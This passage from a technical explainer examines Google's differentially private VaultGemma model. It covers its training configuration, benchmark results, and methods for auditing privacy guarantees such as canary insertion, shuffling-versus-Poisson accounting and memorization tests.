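| Steps | 4,980 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Passes through the data | 33 | 121 | 4 |
| ε | 4.6 | 5.36 | 2 |

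Google trained VaultGemma on the 13 trillion tokens it had assembled for its largest Gemma 2 model. The dataset has so many sequences that each has only about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch, even though batches of half a million are very large by ordinary standards. This is why a noise multiplier of 0.614 is enough for ε = 2. That multiplier is also well above the lower limit of about 0.22 that Ertan and van Dijk's theorem gives for one pass with this many steps.

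The noise-batch ratio is 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Across a billion parameters, the noise vector's length is about 4% of the clipping norm. The old argument against large models doesn't apply here because, with enough data, the batch can grow faster than the square root of the model's size.

Although small, the δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is slightly above 1/N, which is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 12.7 billion sequences. Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping δ below 1/N.

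### Choosing and running the configuration

In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that Google had settled on a model of 1 billion parameters. It then used the scaling laws to decide how much computation training needed and how to divide that between batch size, steps and sequence length.

The team refined the laws first. For each model size and noise-batch ratio, they ran training at seven learning rates, fitted a parabola to the final losses and took the learning rate at its lowest point as the best. They also trained separate runs of five different lengths, whereas McKenna and colleagues had read the loss of a short run from the middle of a long one. That overestimates the loss, probably because the learning rate is still high in the middle of a run. VaultGemma's final loss came within 1% of the prediction, although the model is larger than any in the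 original experiments. This confirms that the laws predict loss well, but it doesn't show that the chosen configuration was the best, because many configurations had similar predicted losses.

The sequence length is 1,024 tokens, shorter than in other Gemma models. Privacy accounting is per sequence rather than per token, so shorter sequences allow more sequences per batch for the same amount of computation.

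Sinha and McKenna write that the project began with uniform batches and switched to Poisson sampling, which gives the same guarantee with less noise. To keep the batch size fixed for the hardware, they padded batches that were too small and trimmed those that were too large. The unusual batch size of 517,989 seems to come from this approach. The run used 2,048 chips, each processing four sequences at a time in 64 rounds, for a capacity of 524,288 sequences. The gap of about 6,300 is almost nine standard deviations of the random batch size, so a batch would almost never exceed the capacity, and padding takes up about 1% of the space.

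Every chip held a copy of the whole model and computed full per-example gradients. VaultGemma uses one embedding matrix of about 295 million weights for both input and output, and computing full gradients avoids the problem that this sharing causes for ghost clipping.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee doesn't cover its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The model uses the standard Gemma tokenizer, which Google built without differential privacy. The risk is probably small, because a vocabulary of 256,000 common word pieces reveals little about any one document.

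### Fifty-three trillion tokens

The amount of text VaultGemma processed follows from its settings:

517,989 sequences × 1,024 tokens × 100,000 steps ≈ 53 trillion tokens

This is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, more than 2,600 times the non-private rule of 20. That rule exaggerates the gap, because companies now train small models for much longer to improve them without raising the cost of running them. Google trained its non-private Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and VaultGemma processed about 26 times as many.

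At six operations per parameter and token, the run took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Under the 20-token rule, the same computation would train a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters. This estimate leaves out the overhead of clipping and noise, which McKenna and colleagues expect to be small on well-designed systems.

### What VaultGemma can do

The next table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and with GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a text, and TriviaQA has factual questions without answer choices.

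| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| ARC, hard | 26.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| HellaSwag | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| BoolQ | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| TriviaQA | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is fair for the easy ARC questions, where VaultGemma and GPT-2 XL score about the same. On HellaSwag, where random guessing would score 25%, VaultGemma is almost 9 points behind. VaultGemma has a third fewer parameters, which might explain a small gap, but it was also trained on much more text, and newer text.

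Two of the entries are uncertain. Google's model card lists VaultGemma's HellaSwag score with ten worked examples in the prompt, but the technical report lists the same score with none. GPT-2 XL's score on the hard ARC questions may be a mistake, because it is higher than Gemma 3's even though GPT-2 XL scores 20 points lower on the easy ones.

The comparison with Gemma 3 1B doesn't isolate the effect of privacy either, because that model is from a later generation and was trained with a different recipe. Still, the largest relative loss is on trivia, as one would expect, with VaultGemma answering fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3 1B.

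The limit on a rare pattern's signal relative to the noise, k · q · √T / σ, suggests why. With VaultGemma's settings, this limit is about k/48 for a fact that appears in k sequences. The signal from a fact in one sequence is therefore at most 2% of the noise's standard deviation, and about 48 sequences would have to agree perfectly for the signal to equal it. Grammar appears in every sequence, but the answer to a trivia question may appear in only a few dozen.

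### Wrong facts in longer answers

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested the same weakness in open-ended writing. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Another language model then split the generated text into separate claims and checked each against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that the real article supported.

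| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random older articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, though it has twice as many parameters. VaultGemma trailed both newer models in every row. The most striking result is in the science row, where VaultGemma and GPT-2 XL did about equally well. Those articles were written after 2020, so VaultGemma's training data probably included them and GPT-2 XL's could not have. The automatic checker agreed only moderately with human judges in a related test, so the small differences mean little, but the gaps of around 10 points are consistent.

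Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries, repeated each one up to 60 times per epoch, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs. Without noise, pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 13 or below, neither the pretrained model nor one that started from random weights learned any of them.

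This supports the general pattern but is weak evidence about the threshold for a model like VaultGemma. The invented facts total only 580 sentences per epoch, so the noise on the average gradient is much greater than in a run with half a million sequences per batch. In a large enough dataset, a fact that makes up a tiny share of the text can still occur in thousands of sequences.

### Since VaultGemma

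Grigorenko and colleagues describe VaultGemma as the first language model with a billion parameters trained privately from scratch. Ramesh and colleagues used it as their example of private pretraining in September 2026. No larger one seems to have been published by early December 2026, though a company could have trained one without publishing it.

Google's public work has moved toward fine-tuning. In the conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale, but the workflow he demonstrated protects a company's own fine-tuning data. VaultGemma could be the starting point for such work when the pretraining data also need protection, but the user then has to accept a much weaker base model.

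Better optimizers might improve private pretraining, but the gains so far depend on the setup. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a private version of Muon, a recent optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix's update to have similar strength in all directions. In language modeling, this version beat DP-Adam with small batches, but DP-Adam did better near the batch size that is best for privacy.

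Data may be the harder limit. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally at ε ≈ 10 would take data from about a billion people. VaultGemma had 12.7 billion records only because each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the privacy unit were a person, as in the 2017 keyboard model, the number of records could not exceed the world's population, about 8 billion, and any real company would have far fewer.

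## Checking that a trained model is as private as stated

A reported ε can mislead because it covers less than a reader would assume, or it can be wrong because the training run differed from the one assumed in the privacy calculation. Many of these problems can be found by reading the privacy statement or the training code, but some appear only when someone attacks the model.

### What counts as one record

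VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to *VaultGemma*, Google sometimes packed several documents into one sequence and sometimes split one document across several sequences. Google also sampled some sources more heavily than others, so the same document could appear in the data up to seven times, though it typically appeared fewer than three times. The guarantee counts identical sequences as separate records.

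Suppose a woman's 3,000-token account of her illness appears twice in the training data. Each copy spans three or four sequences, depending on where it starts, so her text appears in up to eight. Under group privacy, the guarantee for k sequences together multiplies the single-sequence ε by k and δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

| Sequences with her text | ε | e^ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
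| 4 | 8 | 2,981 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 16 | 8.9 million | 0.00015 |
| 13 | 26 | 200 billion | above 1 |

At 13 sequences the bound no longer rules anything out, and seven copies of her account would fill at least 21 sequences. This rule holds for any private algorithm, so a direct analysis of DP-SGD might give lower values. Google's statement, however, covers only single sequences. To protect a whole person, training would have to clip everything that person contributes as one unit, as was done for the 2017 keyboard model.

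Testing the code will not reveal this problem, because the accounting is correct. A reader has to find out what the privacy unit is and how many units one person's data can fill.

### Shuffled batches with Poisson accounting

Most DP-SGD code still shuffles the data, although the accountant assumes Poisson sampling.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares ε under Poisson sampling and shuffling for one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶. With σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling, so the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to almost 60,000. Reading the data in a fixed order gives nearly the same ε as shuffling, so the shuffle adds almost no protection at this noise level. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

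Their proof uses an extreme dataset. Every record except Alice's adds −1 to its batch's sum, while hers adds +1, or 0 if a blank replaces it. With shuffled batches of fixed size b, every batch without Alice's record or the blank totals exactly −b before noise. The remaining batch totals −b + 2 if her record is present and −b + 1 if it isn't. The other batches help an attacker work out which batch contains her record or the blank. Under Poisson sampling, each record enters a batch independently, so the rest of the data doesn't help the attacker locate hers.

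These figures for shuffling are lower bounds, and nobody has a tight upper bound. At large ε, however, Poisson sampling may need more noise than shuffling.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extended the result to several epochs and made Poisson sampling practical on hardware that needs fixed batch sizes. Its method, truncated Poisson sampling, pads or trims each batch to a fixed size, and VaultGemma later used it. Trimming weakens the guarantee slightly, so δ must rise by T · (1 + e^ε) · P, where T is the number of steps and P is the probability that a batch exceeds the maximum size. For VaultGemma, P is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the correction over 100,000 steps is about 10⁻¹², or 1% of the stated δ.

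On 46 million records of online advertisements, truncated Poisson sampling and shuffling gave similar accuracy at the same σ. Shuffling was less accurate at small ε when σ was increased to the level its lower bound requires. The sensible fix is therefore to replace shuffling with truncated Poisson sampling and leave σ unchanged.

Several well-known results relied on the mismatch. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) took 101 combinations of settings from De and colleagues' image models and Li and colleagues' language models, and simulated attacks on the shuffled version of each. For about two-thirds of the combinations, the attacks showed that ε was substantially larger than the Poisson analysis gives. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset, including Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes.

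| Settings from | Dataset | Stated ε | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues | Places-365 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| De and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Li and colleagues | SST-2 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Li and colleagues | QNLI | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Li and colleagues | MNLI | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Li and colleagues | Persona-Chat | 2.99 | 11.08 |

The simulated attacker could choose every gradient in the dataset. No real attacker could do this, but the guarantee is supposed to hold even then. The advertising experiments suggest that rerunning the same settings with Poisson sampling would make the stated ε correct and change accuracy little, so the accuracy results are probably still valid.

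Shuffling is worse for privacy when it is done carelessly, as when a data loader shuffles only within a small buffer, or when code forms the batches first and then shuffles their order. At a stated ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 0.29 for a buffer of 1,000 examples out of 10,000, and at least 1.00 for shuffling ready-made batches. They found code that shuffles ready-made batches in 290 public files for ordinary training, 2.6% of those they compared. Adding DP-SGD to such code does not fix the shuffling. The data loader is the place to check how a run formed its batches. If every batch contains the same number of real examples, the run did not use plain Poisson sampling.

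### Tuning runs left out of the total

Suppose a team tunes on its private data by training 20 models with ε = 1 each and keeping the best. Simple addition gives a total ε of 20. If each run leaks as much as one release with Gaussian noise, exact composition gives about 5.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Liu and Talwar showed that a team can reduce the privacy loss from a hyperparameter search by drawing the number of trials at random from a geometric distribution and releasing only the best model (as described by Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*). If each trial has a privacy loss of ε, the total is 3ε, however many trials the team runs. This result requires δ = 0, which DP-SGD can't provide, but Papernot and Steinke later gave a version based on Rényi differential privacy.

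For a short search, counting every run may give an even lower ε. Five runs at ε = 1 come to about 2.4 by the Gaussian calculation, which is less than 3. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) cites an earlier, similar finding for moderate numbers of candidates.

Many researchers do neither. For example, the experiments in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* (2024) used 20 tuning trials for each privacy budget and random seed. The reported ε excludes these trials, as it did in De and colleagues' work. Readers can spot this omission by checking whether a paper describes a search over settings on the private dataset but reports an ε for a single run.

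The uncounted privacy loss from tuning may be small in practice. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the tuning process, their most realistic attacker learned almost nothing beyond what one training run already leaked. Even their strongest attacker learned much less than the general bound allows, and they then proved a tighter bound for DP-SGD. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the loss is small, and tuning on a different, public dataset avoids the problem.

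### Faults in the code

A programming error can make the noise too small while the accountant still prints the intended ε. For example, VaultGemma's code adds noise separately in each of the 64 rounds that make up a step. Independent draws partly cancel, so each round needs a standard deviation of σC/8 for the total to reach σC. A programmer who divided σC by 64 instead would add only an eighth of the required noise. Training would look normal, and accuracy would probably improve.

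In Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, an examination of 12 open-source privacy libraries, including Opacus, turned up 13 violations of the libraries' guarantees. The paper sorts such faults into four kinds:

- private data reach code that should not depend on them
- the declared sensitivity is too low
- the noise has the wrong scale
- the noise-adding routine itself is faulty

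One auditing tool runs a program on a dataset and records the output of every noise-adding step. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record, reusing the recorded outputs instead of generating new ones. Any value that should depend only on those outputs must be identical in both runs, so a difference means private data have leaked. The tool also measures how far apart the inputs to each noise-adding step are in the two runs. A distance above the declared sensitivity proves the noise is too small.

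This approach needs access to the code. Attacks on the finished output can detect a fault without that access, but they can't show which line caused it. Cebere and colleagues note that these attacks may also need an impractical number of runs if the program is complicated.

### Planting examples to measure a lower bound

An audit turns the definition of differential privacy into an experiment. An attacker looks at the result of training and guesses whether a planted example, called a canary, was in the data. If the false-alarm rate is α, the guarantee limits the detection rate to

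detection rate ≤ e^ε · α + δ

With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no attacker should detect more than about 2.7% of canaries. If an attacker detects 32%, ε must be at least ln(0.32/0.01), or about 3.5, so the stated value is wrong. An audit that finds no such violation doesn't confirm the stated ε, because a better attacker might exist.

Annamalai and colleagues audited a small convolutional network that they trained on 10,000 images of T-shirts and trousers. They used shuffled batches of 100 and set the noise to give ε = 1 under Poisson accounting. One round of the audit went like this:

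1. Toss a coin to decide whether the dataset contains the canary or a blank record with a gradient of zero.
2. Train the network. Whenever the canary comes up, replace its gradient with a fixed vector of length C.
3. In each batch that contains neither the canary nor the blank, replace one image's gradient with the opposite vector.
4. At every step, measure how strongly the noisy gradient points along the fixed vector. With C = 1 and no noise, the result is about +1 for the canary's batch, 0 for the blank's and −1 for the rest.
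5. Compute how much more likely the whole series of measurements is with the canary than without it, and guess "present" if the ratio is above a threshold.

A million rounds took 17 hours on a machine with four GPUs. The researchers measured the rates of both kinds of error and used the upper end of each rate's 95% confidence interval, so that luck would be unlikely to inflate the result. This gave a lower bound on ε of 3.46, more than three times the stated value. At stated values of 2 and 4, the lower bounds were 4.66 and 5.78.

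The result depends heavily on the batch size, the attacker and the number of rounds. With batches of 1,000, the same audit gave an estimate of only 0.96, which doesn't show a violation at ε = 1. Without the opposing vectors in step 3, the estimates stayed below the stated ε in every setting, even though the sampling was just as wrong. In a similar audit on CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 rounds were too few to prove a violation, but 10,000 were enough.

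Training a large language model 10,000 times is impractical. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces the main alternative, which is to plant many independent canaries in a single training run and compare them with similar examples left out. These audits need much less compute but give weaker lower bounds on ε. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), images optimized to be easy to detect raised the bounds several-fold, but the advantage became inconsistent at ε = 1, where the noise hid most of the signal.

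For language models, the canaries must also be text that a model can learn. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generated them with a Gemma 3 model at a raised sampling temperature, which produces odd but mostly coherent passages. In each test they planted 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000 from the same source. They then compared how much fine-tuning on company emails had raised the probability of each group, and checked whether the model could complete a canary's last 10 tokens from the first 50.

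Since the canaries contain nobody's data, an auditor can insert each one several times to test how well training hides a secret shared by a small group, a case that a per-sequence ε covers poorly. Mitchell and colleagues' main results are for models trained without differential privacy, so they show that the test works but provide little evidence about DP-SGD.

### What an ε of 8 allows

Since e^8 is 2,981, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could detect nearly every training record without violating an ε of 8. DP-SGD with moderate noise usually leaks less than this bound allows. If a run leaks as much as a single Gaussian release with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the best possible attacker detects about 8% of training records at that false-alarm rate. When a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, that attacker can guess which about 80% of the time. That would still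 be a serious leak if the records came from an HIV clinic.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the theory does not greatly exaggerate the danger. Audits have come within about 30% of the theoretical ε under several assumptions about the attacker, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. Researchers are therefore unlikely to prove a much lower ε for DP-SGD unless they assume a weaker attacker or an easier training problem.

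Less capable attackers do far worse. In Mivule (2026), *LLM-CEG*, private fine-tuning of a small GPT-2 variant on invented clinical records reduced an attacker's advantage over guessing by 71.5%, with similar results at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8. The attack was probably too weak to measure the difference between these guarantees, so the similar results don't show that ε = 8 is as safe as ε = 0.5.

Modi and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about low audit results. They modified DP-SGD to discard examples that the partly trained model scores as unusual, and proved that this leaves the theoretical ε unchanged. A broad set of existing audits then measured an ε close to zero, and the model lost little accuracy. They leave open whether the modified algorithm actually leaks less or the audits fail because canaries are unusual by design and the filter removes them.

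An ε of 8 is a weak guarantee, although models trained with it have often resisted ordinary attacks well. For data whose exposure would do real harm, it seems unwise to assume that attackers will use only ordinary attacks.

### Two memorization tests on VaultGemma

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages, sampled uniformly across sources, by giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. The test found no exact matches and no near matches, defined as continuations within a 10% edit distance. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison was trained without differential privacy and produced matches at a detectable rate.

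In the 2026 workshop paper *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran nearly the same test on text chosen to be easy to memorize. They started with 15,000 passages of 100 tokens each from the Pile, a public 800 GB text collection. Each passage occurred there at least five times, and its first half had only one continuation anywhere in the collection. They also excluded passages whose endings merely repeated themselves or copied the beginning. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained.

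| Model | Exact match | Within 10% edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 passages exactly, a rate 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's. With five attempts per passage, the rates rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. DP-SGD may not explain all of the difference, because Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters and is a stronger model overall.

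Some of the matches may not be memorization. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check whether VaultGemma had trained on these passages, and they tested no comparable unseen text. But one example is hard to explain without memorization, because the model was given the first half of a cryptographic hash, a string that looks random, and produced the second half.

Diwan and colleagues' search for personal details is much weaker evidence. They sent the model 200 prompts such as "Email address of Mark is" and matched two of the answers to real people through web searches. The prompts combined six templates with ten names, so at most 60 were different and at least 140 were repeats. The repeats added no information because the model always gave its most likely continuation. A common name can also match a real person by chance, and they say that this test isn't calibrated evidence of memorization.

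Neither test contradicts the formal guarantee. For a passage in five sequences, group privacy gives ε = 10, which allows those sequences to make a correct completion about 22,000 times as likely. For a passage in 13 or more sequences, group privacy gives no protection. If a software license appears in 300 sequences, removing one leaves 299, so the model can recite the license either way.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) reports the same separation for a different kind of privacy, with noise added to a language model's outputs instead of its gradients. Attackers had no measurable advantage in telling whether a planted string was in the private data, yet the system still produced the string at essentially the same rate.

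A passage that appears five times in the Pile could easily appear hundreds of times in VaultGemma's training data. At roughly four bytes per token, the Pile has about 200 billion tokens, while VaultGemma's dataset has 13 trillion, 65 times as many. A passage equally common in both would therefore appear about 325 times in VaultGemma's data. By the earlier estimate, 48 sequences in perfect agreement produce a signal equal to the noise's standard deviation, so 325 could reach almost seven standard deviations. One would expect a model trained with DP-SGD at these settings to memorize such text.

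Repetition explains the 7.6% completion rate better than it explains why Google found no matches, because a uniform sample should also contain some widely copied text. If VaultGemma completes such text 7.6% of the time, finding no matches in a million passages implies, with 95% confidence, that widely copied text made up less than about 1 in 25,000 of the passages in Google's sample. That seems low for a mixture of web pages and code, although Google filtered the data to reduce recitation.

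Google's count of zero completions is surprising even for text VaultGemma never saw. In the comparison that Barmina and colleagues describe, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model completed 0.02% of unseen 50-token endings, or 200 in a million. VaultGemma is far smaller and should complete fewer, but a count of zero suggests that Google's sample or its matching rule excluded predictable passages. Google could resolve much of this by taking the passages that VaultGemma completes and counting how often each one occurs in its training data. For future models, planting invented passages in 1, 5, 50 or 500 training sequences each would show directly how many copies it takes before a private model starts to reproduce them.
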